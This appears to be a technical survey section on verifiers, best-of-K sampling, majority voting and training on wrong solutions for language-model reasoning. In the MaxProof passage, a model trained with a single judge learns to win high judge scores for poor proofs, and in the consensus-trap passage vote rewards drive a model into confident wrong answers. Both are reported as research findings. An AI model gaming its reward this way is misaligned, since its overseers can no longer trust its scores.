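Correct examples are more useful for learning to produce solutions than for learning to judge them, because a generator can keep to the kinds of solution it has good evidence for, while a verifier has to judge whatever it receives. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any countable list of languages, an algorithm that sees only valid sentences from one of them can eventually produce new valid sentences without error. Kalavasis and colleagues show that, for most lists, a broad class of generators that includes current language models cannot do this and also cover the full range of valid sentences. Adding negative examples makes it possible for every countable list.

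*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) supports the case for correct examples with an algorithm that learns to give acceptable answers from demonstrations alone. The number of mistakes it makes grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate rules. Maximum likelihood, the usual way of training on correct solutions, can fail in the same setting.

With infinitely many candidate rules, even learning to answer correctly can require feedback on mistakes. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, give an example with three possible answers to every question. Under all but one of the rules, answer 1 is always right, along with either 2 or 3, depending on the question. Under the remaining rule, 2 and 3 are always right and 1 is always wrong. If the demonstrator never uses answer 1, the learner can't tell which kind of rule applies.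 If the learner tries answer 1 once and is told whether it was right, it can answer every later question correctly.

Sampling can make up for some missing training data on the generator's side. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) studies how many demonstrations a model needs to match its demonstrator when it may give k responses and only the best one counts. For every k of at least 2, that number grows in proportion to 1/ε, even if the demonstrator is imperfect. But this coverage result assumes that something else picks out the best response, so it doesn't show that sampling can replace a trained verifier.

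These results give some support to V-STaR's decision to keep wrong solutions for the verifier.

### Applying the theory to pretrained models

The theorems describe a learner that starts with no preference among the candidate rules. But a pretrained language model has already learned a great deal about what valid reasoning looks like, so it may need few or no labels to prefer validity to layout.

Some evidence suggests that few labels are enough. *PARALLAX* (2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect false answers. Two came close to their best performance with 250 labelled examples, about 15% of a training set drawn from the question collection TruthfulQA. A third did not reliably beat chance with fewer than 500. Pretraining therefore seems to let probes learn from far fewer labels, but these probes still needed some, so the result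 doesn't show that a system can do without them.

Other detectors use no labels. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, includes several that need no training and instead compare multiple sampled answers. One of these, SelfCheckGPT, relies on the fact that true claims tend to recur across samples while false ones vary. The theory of Karbasi and colleagues covers only whether a model can produce a statement, not how often it does, so sampling can achieve more than their impossibility result suggests. Like majority voting, though, this approach fails when the model repeats the same mistake.

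Another objection is that the lower bounds use artificial lists of rules. In the construction with 1000 groups, learning that one group is correct reveals almost nothing about the others. Real mistakes have more structure, and a model that has learned why one subtraction is valid can probably judge many similar ones. The linear growth therefore describes the worst case, and 139,000 is not a forecast for any real verifier.

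Developers usually label solutions by their final answers, which makes the labels noisy, but the noise is less of a problem for negative examples than for positive ones. A wrong final answer is good evidence of an error somewhere, unless the reference answer or the matching script is at fault. A right answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning, since flawed reasoning can reach it too.

Such flaws are especially harmful to the cautious positive-only learner, because a single faulty solution labelled as correct makes it discard h* and lose the guarantee that it never accepts an error. A learner with both kinds of label can instead choose the verifier that disagrees with the fewest labels. Under Balcan and colleagues' theory for lists without a perfect verifier, this takes about 8,500 examples with the numbers used above. The chosen verifier is then within five percentage points of the best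 one on the list, as measured by the same imperfect labels. The flaws in the reasoning matter less if the only aim is to submit the right final answer.

The poor transfer of trained verifiers also affects how developers should test them. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends testing every detector on a dataset other than the one it was trained on, and comparing it with naive classifiers that use only superficial features of the training set. This comparison would reveal whether a verifier had learned the layout rule from badly chosen negative examples.

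The problem gets worse when the generator reacts to the verifier. *Verify to Amplify*, by Balcan and colleagues, constructs a case in which a generator responds to being wrongly rejected by proposing a bad step that it otherwise almost never proposes. A perfect verifier never rejects wrongly, so transcripts of its work almost never contain that step, and a verifier trained on them does not learn to reject it. The remedy is to let the verifier make its own mistakes during training and have an expert correct them.

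In best-of-K, the generator doesn't receive the verdicts, so this problem doesn't arise. The first theorem's assumption that training and test solutions come from the same source is therefore reasonable, as long as the developer doesn't change the generator or the type of problem. Even so, a 5% error rate may be too high for hard problems, where nearly all candidates are wrong.

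## The view that training and sampling trade within limits

On the third view, sampling and training both use evidence about which solutions are right. A system that draws eight solutions and checks them can submit the best one and discard the rest. It can also keep the checked solutions as training data, so that later the generator needs fewer attempts or the verifier makes fewer mistakes. Sampling and training can therefore partly replace each other, but the substitution should work less well the further a developer pushes it, and stop working once the checks are wrong too often.

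### The same checks in training and at test time

*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) uses the same checking procedure for training and for sampling at inference, without reference answers. A Qwen3 model writes eight solutions to a question and checks each one in four calls. It predicts the question from the solution, compares the prediction with the real question, looks for factual and logical errors, and assesses whether the solution is complete and correct. The model repeats these four calls five times, and a solution passes only if every verdict is favourable.

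In the training version, the model applied the procedure to 53,125 mathematics questions, and Lee and Liang fine-tuned it on the solutions that passed. The fine-tuned model then answered each test question once. In the test-time version, the original model applied the procedure to each test question and submitted a solution that passed, which took up to 8 + 8 × 4 × 5 = 168 calls per question. Lee and Liang tested both versions on two recent competitions, AIME 2026 and the February 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT).

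| Model | Test | Original, 1 call | Fine-tuned, 1 call | Test-time checks, up to 168 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | AIME | 9.7% | 12.7% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | HMMT | 6.7% | 10.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME | 59.3% | 69.3% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | HMMT | 39.3% | 46.0% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME | 62.0% | 64.7% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT | 42.3% | 48.7% | 47.0% |

Fine-tuning did better in five of the six comparisons, and test-time checking won only on AIME with the 8B model. Lee and Liang conclude that the two uses are complementary. No margin is larger than three points, and the largest favours test-time checking, so I would call the accuracy a tie. However, test-time checking takes as many as 168 calls per question, compared with one for the fine-tuned model.

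Some of the gain from fine-tuning didn't depend on the checks. When the 4B model trained on its own unfiltered solutions, it gained 3.0 points on AIME and 1.7 on HMMT, compared with 10.0 and 6.7 with the full procedure. In programming, unfiltered training made the model worse. The 10-point gain on AIME may also be partly luck, since repeating the checks three times instead of five gave a gain of only 1.7 points.

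Neither version trains a verifier, and the training version trains only on accepted solutions. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can move sampling effort from test time into training with little loss, but it doesn't show whether either version would match a verifier trained on wrong solutions. It also leaves out the obvious combination of the two, a fine-tuned model that runs the checks at test time.

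### How much of a search a model can absorb

Liu, Qian and Chen (2026) studied the limits of this conversion in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*. They used multiple-choice logic questions from LogiQA 2.0 and ReClor, where a program can check the answer exactly. For each training question, a model gave one answer and then eight more samples. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on questions where the single answer was wrong and at least one of the eight samples was right. They used the wrong answers to select which correct answers to train on, but never as training text.

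| Model | Test | One answer, before | One answer, after | Pass@8, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | LogiQA 2.0 | 50.3% | 62.6% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ReClor | 55.4% | 70.7% | 81.4% |
| Mistral-7B | LogiQA 2.0 | 47.3% | 51.9% | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | ReClor | 48.8% | 54.3% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LogiQA 2.0 | 68.5% | 68.8% | 70.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ReClor | 72.2% | 72.5% | 74.4% |

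For Llama and Mistral, one answer after training was about as good as the best of two to four samples before training, chosen by a perfect checker. Even this comparison overstates what the search contributed, because Llama also improved when it trained on the same number of questions it had already answered correctly. That training raised its LogiQA score by 5.5 points to 55.8%, compared with a total gain of 12.3 points.

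To see where the gains come from, Liu and colleagues split the change in accuracy into three terms:

change = p_S · κ_S + p_U · κ_U − p_G · ρ_G

Here p_G is the share of test questions that the original model answers correctly at once, p_S the share it misses at first but solves within eight samples, and p_U the share it misses every time. Training corrects a fraction κ_S or κ_U of the misses and spoils a fraction ρ_G of the correct answers. For Llama on LogiQA, this gives

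0.266 × 0.547 + 0.231 × 0.310 − 0.503 × 0.188 ≈ 0.146 + 0.072 − 0.095 = 0.123

So training spoiled almost one in five of the answers that Llama used to get right, but accuracy still rose because training corrected more answers than it spoiled. Qwen already solves on the first attempt nearly every question it can solve with extra sampling, so its p_S is only 0.021. Even if training corrected all the questions that Qwen now solves only with extra sampling, the first term would add just two points.

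Drawing more samples per failed question also had diminishing returns. Llama got 60% to 80% of the gain over training on solved questions alone when the only failures in its training set were those recovered by the first sample, with already solved questions filling the other places. Adding failures that took five to eight samples to recover made no measurable difference. They displaced solved questions from the training set, and the model then forgot roughly as much as it learned.

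Liu and colleagues also used reference answers to include failures that sampling had not recovered. With the same training budget, Llama's accuracy was 9.5 points lower on LogiQA and 6.9 points lower on ReClor than with search-recovered failures. In a smaller follow-up on ReClor, most of this gap disappeared when the training set also included many solved questions and training ran longer, so problems that sampling fails to solve can still be useful as training data.

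These answers are short, often just an option letter, and eight guesses at a multiple-choice question will often include the right one by luck. The evidence on longer reasoning is thinner. On 600 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 62.8% to 66.1%, compared with 64.1% when it trained on a random mix of verified solutions. The difference between the two results could be due to chance.

### Making the missing labels

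So far the extra samples have only supplied correct solutions, but they can also be used to label wrong ones, which matters when a developer has no reference answers.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to verify solutions step by step. The model first wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked every solution 16 times without seeing the answer. For each solution, the researchers labelled every step correct or incorrect by majority vote of the 16 checks, and kept one written check that agreed with the majority on every step. They fine-tuned the 14B model on about 63,000 of these checks.

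They tested it on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first error. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct solutions and accuracy on faulty ones, so a verifier cannot score well by accepting every solution.

| Source of the training labels | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| None (the 14B model, prompted as a judge) | 52.2 |
| One check by the 32B model | 63.9 |
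| One check by the 32B model, shown the reference answer | 66.4 |
| Step-by-step vote over 16 checks by the 32B model | 67.5 |
| Step-by-step vote over 16 checks by a 14B model | 65.1 |

Voting over unaided checks did 1.1 points better than giving the checker the reference answer. Rahman and colleagues think the reference answer distracts the checker, which then approves flawed steps if the final answer is right and rejects sound steps if it is wrong. The difference is small, though, and no version combined reference answers with voting.

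The last row is more relevant to the third view because the checker was no larger than the model being trained, so a stronger teacher can't explain most of the rise from 52.2 to 65.1. The prompts differed, so part of the rise may come from the format of the checks, but repeated sampling does seem to have produced useful negative examples from a model that judged poorly when simply asked. Sampling was used here to help train on wrong solutions, so the result doesn't support doing without them.

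Proofs are harder to label because there is no final answer to compare. *ProofVerifier* (2026) labeled proofs by agreement among several language models, with people auditing selected portions. This produced 20,900 training examples with less than a twelfth of the human work needed to check them all.

### When the vote is wrong

When labels come from a vote, the vote's errors enter training and can grow there. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied this in test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), where a model writes many solutions to a problem and gets a reward for each one that agrees with the majority answer. With Qwen3-1.7B, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 95% at the start of training to about 80% at the end, while the share of problems with a correct majority answer stayed at around 70%.

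The rewards can be right more often than the majority answers because wrong solutions that don't match a wrong majority answer still correctly get no reward. In the chicken-feed problem, the right answer is 20 cups and the most common answer was 2. Suppose that 7 of 32 solutions give 2, 5 give 20, and the other 20 give various other wrong answers. The 7 wrong solutions that give 2 get a reward and the 5 right ones don't, but the other 20 correctly get nothing, so 20 of the 32 rewards are right. Training then makes 2 more common. Once 30 solutions give 2 and the other two give 20, every reward is wrong.

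Pan and colleagues call this the consensus trap. Rahman and colleagues also encountered it when they used a vote over 16 solutions directly as a reward. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained with reference answers, but after 150 steps it collapsed into giving identical wrong answers. Ordinary majority voting doesn't change the generator, so a wrong vote affects only the question being answered.

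CoVerRL's remedy is to train the same model as a verifier too. For each problem, the verifier checks up to eight solutions that reach the majority answer, and CoVerRL trains on the problem only if more than half pass. The verifier also learns from the votes, with solutions that reach the majority answer counted as correct and solutions that reach the least common answer counted as wrong. It trains on equal numbers of each. Without this balance, a related method's verifier ended up rejecting everything.

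On Qwen3-1.7B, the share of correct majority answers among the problems kept for training rose from 75% to 88%, and more than 90% of the rewards stayed correct. After the model had a chance to revise its answer, its accuracy averaged 38.7% over four benchmarks, compared with 33.0% for TTRL. When Pan and colleagues left the verifier untrained but kept the rest of the method, the average was 33.5%. Most of the gain over TTRL in this experiment therefore came from training the verifier on manufactured negative examples.

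The trained verifier was still weak. It accepted about 95% of correct solutions, but its false positive rate fell only from about 78% to just over 50%. One reason may be that its negative examples were solutions with the least common answer, which is rarely the most convincing mistake. Even so, the verifier learned to reject about 40% of wrong solutions whose answers were fairly popular, which a vote cannot do.

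### A trained verifier with a large search

A developer who has the resources for both training and extra sampling will use both. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for olympiad proofs built on MiniMax's M3 model. The system scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, both at gold-medal level. *Generate, Critique, Repair*, by Engineer's Codex, reports that the same model scored 27 and 26 with a single attempt per problem, so the search added eight and ten points.

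The developer, MiniMax, explains the training in a longer account, *MaxProof*. The model first learned to write proofs by reinforcement learning, with other companies' frontier models as judges. Each proof received the lowest of three judges' scores, because MiniMax preferred rejecting some good proofs to rewarding bad ones. MiniMax had learned this from an earlier model trained with a single judge. During that model's training, the share of proofs that the judge scored highly but an independent scorer rated poorly rose from 2.9% to 8.0%, while the proofs became longer and more uniform in layout.

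MiniMax used the failed proofs and the judges' comments on them to train the model in two further skills, verification and repair, so neither skill required new sampling just to find mistakes. For verification, the model had to find the errors in a proof and then give a verdict, with 70% of the reward for the errors and 30% for the verdict. Without the reward for finding errors, a model could learn to guess the verdict from the style of the proof. For repair, the model rewrote failed proofs, and MiniMax kept the rewrites that passed.

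At test time, a typical run starts with 32 proofs and checks each four times. Each of up to ten rounds then takes four promising proofs and produces two revisions of each, one a local repair and the other a fresh rewrite. A problem therefore uses at most 32 + 10 × 8 = 112 proofs and 448 checks before a final tournament to select the winner. The run stops early only when two proofs pass all their checks, because a single perfect score could be a false positive.

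MiniMax doesn't report results for the same search with an untrained verifier, so we can't say how many of the extra points depended on training the verifier on wrong proofs. Even with a trained verifier, choosing the best proof remained a bottleneck, and on some problems the pool contained a better proof than the one submitted.

### The cost of training a verifier

A developer who already samples solutions to train a generator, as MiniMax did, gets the wrong ones as a by-product. One who starts from nothing has to pay for the samples. Suppose the generator writes 48 solutions for each of 7,500 training problems. That is 360,000 generations, the same as drawing 64 candidates for each of 5,625 questions. The break-even number of questions is

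N = (D + L + F) / (c₋ − c₊)

where D, L and F are the costs of collecting the solutions, labelling them and fine-tuning the verifier. c₊ is the cost per question with the trained verifier, and c₋ is the cost per question of reaching the same accuracy without it. Beyond N questions, training is cheaper.

A convenient unit here is the generation, the compute needed to write one solution. Checking a final answer with a script takes almost no compute. Training on a solution takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as generating it with a model of the same size, so one pass over 360,000 solutions adds about 1,080,000 generations. If there are no reference answers and a model has to check each solution 16 times, as in ScalePRM, labelling adds another 5,760,000 generations, assuming a check is about as long as a solution.

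The table assumes that the trained system needs 64 candidates per question and that a system without the verifier needs either twice or ten times as many. It leaves out the compute needed to select among the candidates.

| Costs included | Total, in generations | Break-even at 128 candidates | Break-even at 640 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting solutions | 360,000 | 5,625 questions | 625 questions |
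| Also fine-tuning | 1,440,000 | 22,500 questions | 2,500 questions |
| Also 16 checks per solution | 7,200,000 | 112,500 questions | 12,500 questions |

These numbers are small for a service with millions of users, even in the bottom row. Extra sampling takes less compute in every case shown for a researcher with a few hundred hard problems. The comparison leaves out the compute needed for selection, which favours sampling if the untrained alternative is a judge that writes out its reasoning many times per candidate.

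Lee and Liang's figures allow the same calculation for fine-tuning a generator. Building their mathematics data took up to 53,125 × 168 = 8,925,000 calls, and the fine-tuned model saves up to 167 calls per question, so it breaks even after about 53,400 questions. This is close to the 53,125 training questions because the developer runs the procedure once on each of them instead of on each user's question. Fine-tuning the 4B model added roughly 9% to the compute, counting each training example as three generations, as before.

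If a developer replaces the generator every few months and the old verifier transfers poorly, N includes only the questions answered between replacements.

Above all, the break-even formula applies only to accuracies that the system without the trained verifier can also reach with enough samples. One of the selectors that Brown and colleagues tried on MATH, for example, levelled off at about 41%. If a better-trained verifier had reached 45% on the same candidates, no number of extra samples would have closed the gap, so there would be no c₋ to put into the formula for that selector.

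## Where accuracy levels off as samples are added

A selector's accuracy levels off because it accepts some wrong candidates, and its error rates determine where. Iyengar works this out for a system that uses a verifier to accept or reject each candidate, then submits one of the accepted candidates at random.

### The ceiling for an accept-or-reject verifier

For a given problem, let p be the probability that a candidate is correct, τ the verifier's true positive rate and f its false positive rate. A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp. The verifier accepts a candidate, rightly or wrongly, with probability

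s = τp + f(1 − p)

It rejects all K candidates with probability (1 − s)^K, and otherwise the system has something to submit. To find the probability that the submission is correct, Iyengar puts the candidates in random order and takes the first accepted one, which is the same as picking an accepted one at random. That candidate is correct with probability a/s, whatever K is. Multiplying the two factors gives

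success = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^K)

As K grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches a/s, the ceiling.

If a problem has p = 0.3 and two verifiers each accept 90% of correct candidates, then a = 0.27 for both. The first verifier also accepts 30% of wrong candidates, so s = 0.27 + 0.21 = 0.48 and its ceiling is 0.56. The second accepts 5% of wrong candidates, so s = 0.27 + 0.035 = 0.305 and its ceiling is 0.89.

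| Candidates | Coverage | Success, f = 0.05 | Success, f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.56 |

The better verifier reaches an accuracy of 0.59 with three candidates, a level the worse one never reaches. With only one candidate, the two are equally accurate because neither can choose a wrong candidate over a correct one.

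The formula assumes that candidates for the same problem are independent and that submitting nothing counts as a failure. The second assumption matters only when K is small. In Iyengar's data from a coding agent, filtering a single attempt through an LLM verifier reduced the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and there was nothing else to submit. With many candidates, the verifier almost always accepts something, so this assumption doesn't affect the ceiling. The independence assumption matters more at large K, where near-duplicate solutions could make the formula inaccurate.

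Rewriting the ceiling shows which errors matter:

a/s = 1 / (1 + (f/τ) · (1 − p)/p)

For a given problem, the accuracy ceiling depends only on the ratio f/τ. A verifier with τ = 0.45 and f = 0.025 has the same ceiling as the better verifier in the table, 0.89, but it accepts candidates half as often and needs seven candidates to reach 0.59. Extra sampling can therefore make up for correct solutions that a verifier rejects, but not for wrong solutions that it accepts.

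Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight LLM judges on Llama-3.1-70B's solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. On average, the judges accepted 93% of the correct solutions and 51% of the wrong ones. On a problem with p = 0.3, those rates would give a ceiling of 0.44.

### False positives in code tests

Unit tests show the ceiling clearly because researchers can check them against more thorough tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) did this for HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. It used the original tests as the verifier and extended versions of them to decide whether a program was correct. One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also rounded them down to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

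The researchers drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval exercise and 50 per MBPP exercise from each model. They calculated how often a program that passed the original tests was correct, which is the accuracy a model would reach with unlimited resampling. For several weaker models, this was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so no amount of sampling with those tests would let them match it.

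Much of the effect came from exercises with poor tests, so better tests would raise the ceilings. The study is good evidence that accuracy levels off, but it does not show how much training verifiers on wrong solutions would raise the ceiling, because people wrote the tests and the study did not compare trained with untrained verifiers.

Iyengar repeated the analysis and found what looks like the opposite pattern. The share of wrong programs that passed the original HumanEval tests rose with the generator's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The findings are compatible because a stronger model also writes far fewer wrong programs, so its accuracy can still level off higher. Suppose one model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, while another is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. If all correct programs pass, accuracy levels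 off at 0.95 for the first model and 0.88 for the second.

Unlike fixed tests, a verifier that outputs a score has an adjustable threshold. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from the 8B version. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this was true of only nine. Resetting the threshold may therefore fix some of the problems verifiers have with a new generator, and it requires a small labelled sample but no retraining.

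More samples can even do harm if submitting a wrong answer is worse than submitting nothing. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1, no submission a value of 0, and a wrong program that passed the tests a negative value. When that negative value was −4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in this experiment, even with free compute.

Their explanation is that most exercises are either easy or hard for a given model. In their simplified description of Llama-3.1-8B, 58% of exercises are easy and the model solves them 87% of the time, while the other 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first attempt, the system submits a correct program with probability 0.56 and a wrong one with probability 0.11. If the tests reject the first program, the exercise is probably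 hard, and the probabilities for the second attempt are 0.26 and 0.19. If they reject the second program too, the probabilities for the third are 0.15 and 0.21. If submitting a wrong program does as much harm as submitting a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts.

### Submitting the highest-scoring candidate

Best-of-K has no threshold. As K grows, the submitted candidate's score approaches the top of the verifier's range. Iyengar proves that accuracy then approaches the share of correct candidates among those scoring near the top, if that share settles to a fixed value as scores approach the top. This limit can be higher or lower than the share of correct candidates among all accepted ones.

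Suppose a verifier gives scores of 1, 2 or 3, and a typical 1,000 candidates for a problem score as follows.

| Score | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 28 | 10% |
| 2 | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| 1 | 57 | 602 | 9% |

This verifier is useful overall, but it gives its highest score, 3, to a rare kind of mistake. With a few candidates, the best score is usually 2 and the submission is usually correct. With many, at least one candidate almost always scores 3, and that candidate is probably wrong. If the system breaks ties at random, accuracy rises from 0.30 with one candidate to 0.60 with seven, then falls below 0.30 at 39 and reaches 0.13 at 100. It approaches 0.10 as more candidates are added.

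A system that picked at random among all samples scored 2 or 3 would approach 0.71. The better rule depends on the verifier. In Iyengar's coding-agent data, submitting the top-scoring patch beat each of the three fixed thresholds tested whenever there were at least two attempts. Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers into one score, selected correct answers for 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for LLM judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reached only about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from asking one judge once.

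### The shape of the ROC curve

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, connect these results to a standard tool for studying classifiers, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw one, start with a threshold so strict that the verifier accepts nothing, then lower it gradually and plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The curve runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-K accuracy on a problem depends only on p and this curve. If T(f) is the true positive rate at false positive rate f, then for K of at least 2

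accuracy = 1 − K(1 − p) ∫₀¹ ψ(f)^(K−1) df, with ψ(f) = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − T(f))

Here ψ(f) is the probability that a candidate scores below the threshold at f. The exponent is K − 1 because a wrong candidate wins only if the other K − 1 candidates all score below it. The integral averages over the possible scores of the wrong candidate, and the factor K(1 − p) counts the wrong candidates that could win.

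At large K, only the start of the curve matters. If it leaves the origin with slope m, accuracy approaches

mp / (mp + 1 − p)

This is the earlier ceiling with m in place of τ/f. In the three-score example, 1% of correct candidates and 4% of wrong ones get the top score, so m = 0.25 and the limit is 0.10. If some correct candidates score higher than any wrong one, the curve starts above zero and the limit is 1.

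The curve also shows whether accuracy can fall as K grows. If its slope never increases from left to right, a higher score always means at least as good a chance of being correct, so best-of-K accuracy never falls. In the three-score example, the slope rises from 0.25 to 8 after the top score, so accuracy can fall.

Dorner and colleagues also analyse a system that keeps drawing candidates until one passes a threshold. Its accuracy has the same limit as that of best-of-K, and if the ROC curve's slope never increases, it does at least as well as best-of-K for the same average number of candidates. With the two accept-or-reject verifiers described earlier, the system reaches its ceiling after an average of 1/s candidates, which is 3.3 for the better verifier and 2.1 for the worse one. However, it cannot easily draw candidates in parallel, and the amount of computation varies from one question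 to the next.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, reach the same ceiling by another route. They treat selection as moving probability from the generator's wrong solutions to its correct ones. For a system that submits the first accepted candidate, with no limit on how far its output may differ from the generator's, the shortfall from perfect accuracy is

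(1 − p) · (1 − (p/s) · J), with J = τ − f

For the two verifiers in the first table, this gives 0.11 and 0.44, matching the ceilings of 0.89 and 0.56. J (Youden's index), a common summary of a classifier's accuracy, doesn't determine the ceiling by itself. With p = 0.3, a verifier with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.3 has a J of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.56, while one with τ = 0.62 and f = 0.02 has the same J and a ceiling of 0.93.

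Mukherjee and colleagues also study systems whose output must stay close to the generator's. As they relax this limit, the gap between these systems and the best permitted one first grows, then may shrink if the verifier is accurate enough, and finally stops changing.

### How common a decline is

A verifier can rank correct solutions higher on average and still fail at large K. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show this for scores that follow normal distributions, with mean μc and standard deviation σc for correct candidates and μw and σw for wrong ones. The highest of n such scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). With few candidates the means matter most, but as n grows the spread takes over. If μc is larger than μw but σw is larger than σc, accuracy at first rises with K and eventually falls towards zero.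 The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

K* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

With means one unit apart and σc = 1, K* is about 3,000 if σw = 1.25 but about 7 if σw = 1.5. A small change in the spread of the wrong solutions' scores can therefore determine whether a developer ever sees the decline.

Yano and colleagues applied six reward models to solutions that Brown and colleagues had sampled. Correct solutions had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong ones often had a wider spread. As samples were added, best-of-K accuracy often rose more slowly than coverage, levelled off or fell. Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier on both correct and wrong solutions, and accuracy still fell with more than 400 candidates.

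A system can limit the drop in accuracy from extra samples without using labels. Yano and colleagues fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores seen so far, treat the higher one as the scores of correct candidates, and stop sampling once K passes the estimated K*. On problems where accuracy would have fallen, this improved accuracy and saved compute. But the method relies on the higher-scoring group being the correct one, and it only prevents the decline, without raising the verifier's peak accuracy.

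### Majority voting

A majority vote has no false positive rate, but as K grows, it settles on the generator's most common answer, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose the generator gives the correct answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered other answers the rest of the time. With 16 candidates, coverage is 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or more than 0.99. But with more candidates, the observed shares of the top two answers approach 30% and 40%, so the probability that the vote picks the correct one falls to about 11% with 100 candidates and below 0.01% with 1,000.

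As samples are added, majority voting settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. With unlimited samples, voting accuracy on a benchmark is therefore the share of problems whose most common answer is correct, leaving aside ties. This is why voting over Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MATH solutions stays near 43% in Iyengar's analysis, even though at least one sampled solution is correct for 98% of the problems. For more than half of the problems, the model can produce the right answer but produces some wrong answer more often.

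Voting accuracy on a benchmark can also rise and then fall as samples are added. Accuracy on easy problems improves quickly with the first few votes, while accuracy on problems whose most common answer is wrong falls more slowly, as that answer becomes more certain to win. A developer who tests only small values of K could miss the decline.

### Why real curves bend earlier

The first table describes one problem with p = 0.3. A benchmark with an average solve rate of 0.3 usually levels off at a lower accuracy, because most of the correct candidates come from the easier problems. Suppose half of the problems have p = 0.57 and the other half have p = 0.03, with the same two verifiers.

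| Ceiling | f = 0.05 | f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Every problem at p = 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Easier half, p = 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Harder half, p = 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Average of the two halves | 0.66 | 0.44 |

Accuracy also levels off earlier on the easier half. With three candidates, the better verifier has made about 90% of its possible gain there, but only about 20% on the harder half. After that, accuracy rises slowly. The verifiers differ most on the harder half, where the better one's ceiling is more than four times the other's.

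Llama-3-8B-Instruct's solve rates are uneven across MATH problems. Drawing some of the samples from a second model has limited benefit, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems. Mixing samples from the two added 1.6 points, compared with the roughly five it would have added if their failures had been independent.

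Accuracy also levels off with newer models. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that two selection methods using gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of the model in the informatics olympiad experiment, levelled off on a set of programming problems. On problems from the February 2025 Harvard-MIT mathematics tournament, selection accuracy remained far below coverage. With 128 candidates per problem from that tournament, peak accuracy was eight points higher under one way of organising the model's comparisons than under another. Developers can therefore sometimes raise the accuracy an untrained judge reaches by changing how it compares candidates.

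### Why small samples do not predict large ones

With two candidates, best-of-K accuracy depends on p and the probability that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one, counting ties as half. That probability equals the area under the ROC curve, a common verifier metric. In the three-score example it is 0.82, which seems good, and adding the second candidate raises accuracy from 0.30 to 0.43. These figures are not enough to predict that accuracy later falls to 0.10 as more candidates are added.

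Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any verifier whose accuracy approaches a limit below 1, and any range of K that a developer has tested, there are other verifiers with practically identical results over that range whose accuracy goes to 0 or to 1 beyond it. This is because very rare candidates can determine the limit. If one candidate in 10,000 scores above all the others, a pool of 64 contains such a candidate less than 1% of the time, so it barely affects the curve. A pool of 50,000 contains such a candidate more than 99% of the time, so accuracy depends almost entirely on whether these candidates are correct. If the developer knows that the ROC curve's slope never increases, they can rule out a fall, but accuracy could still go to 1.

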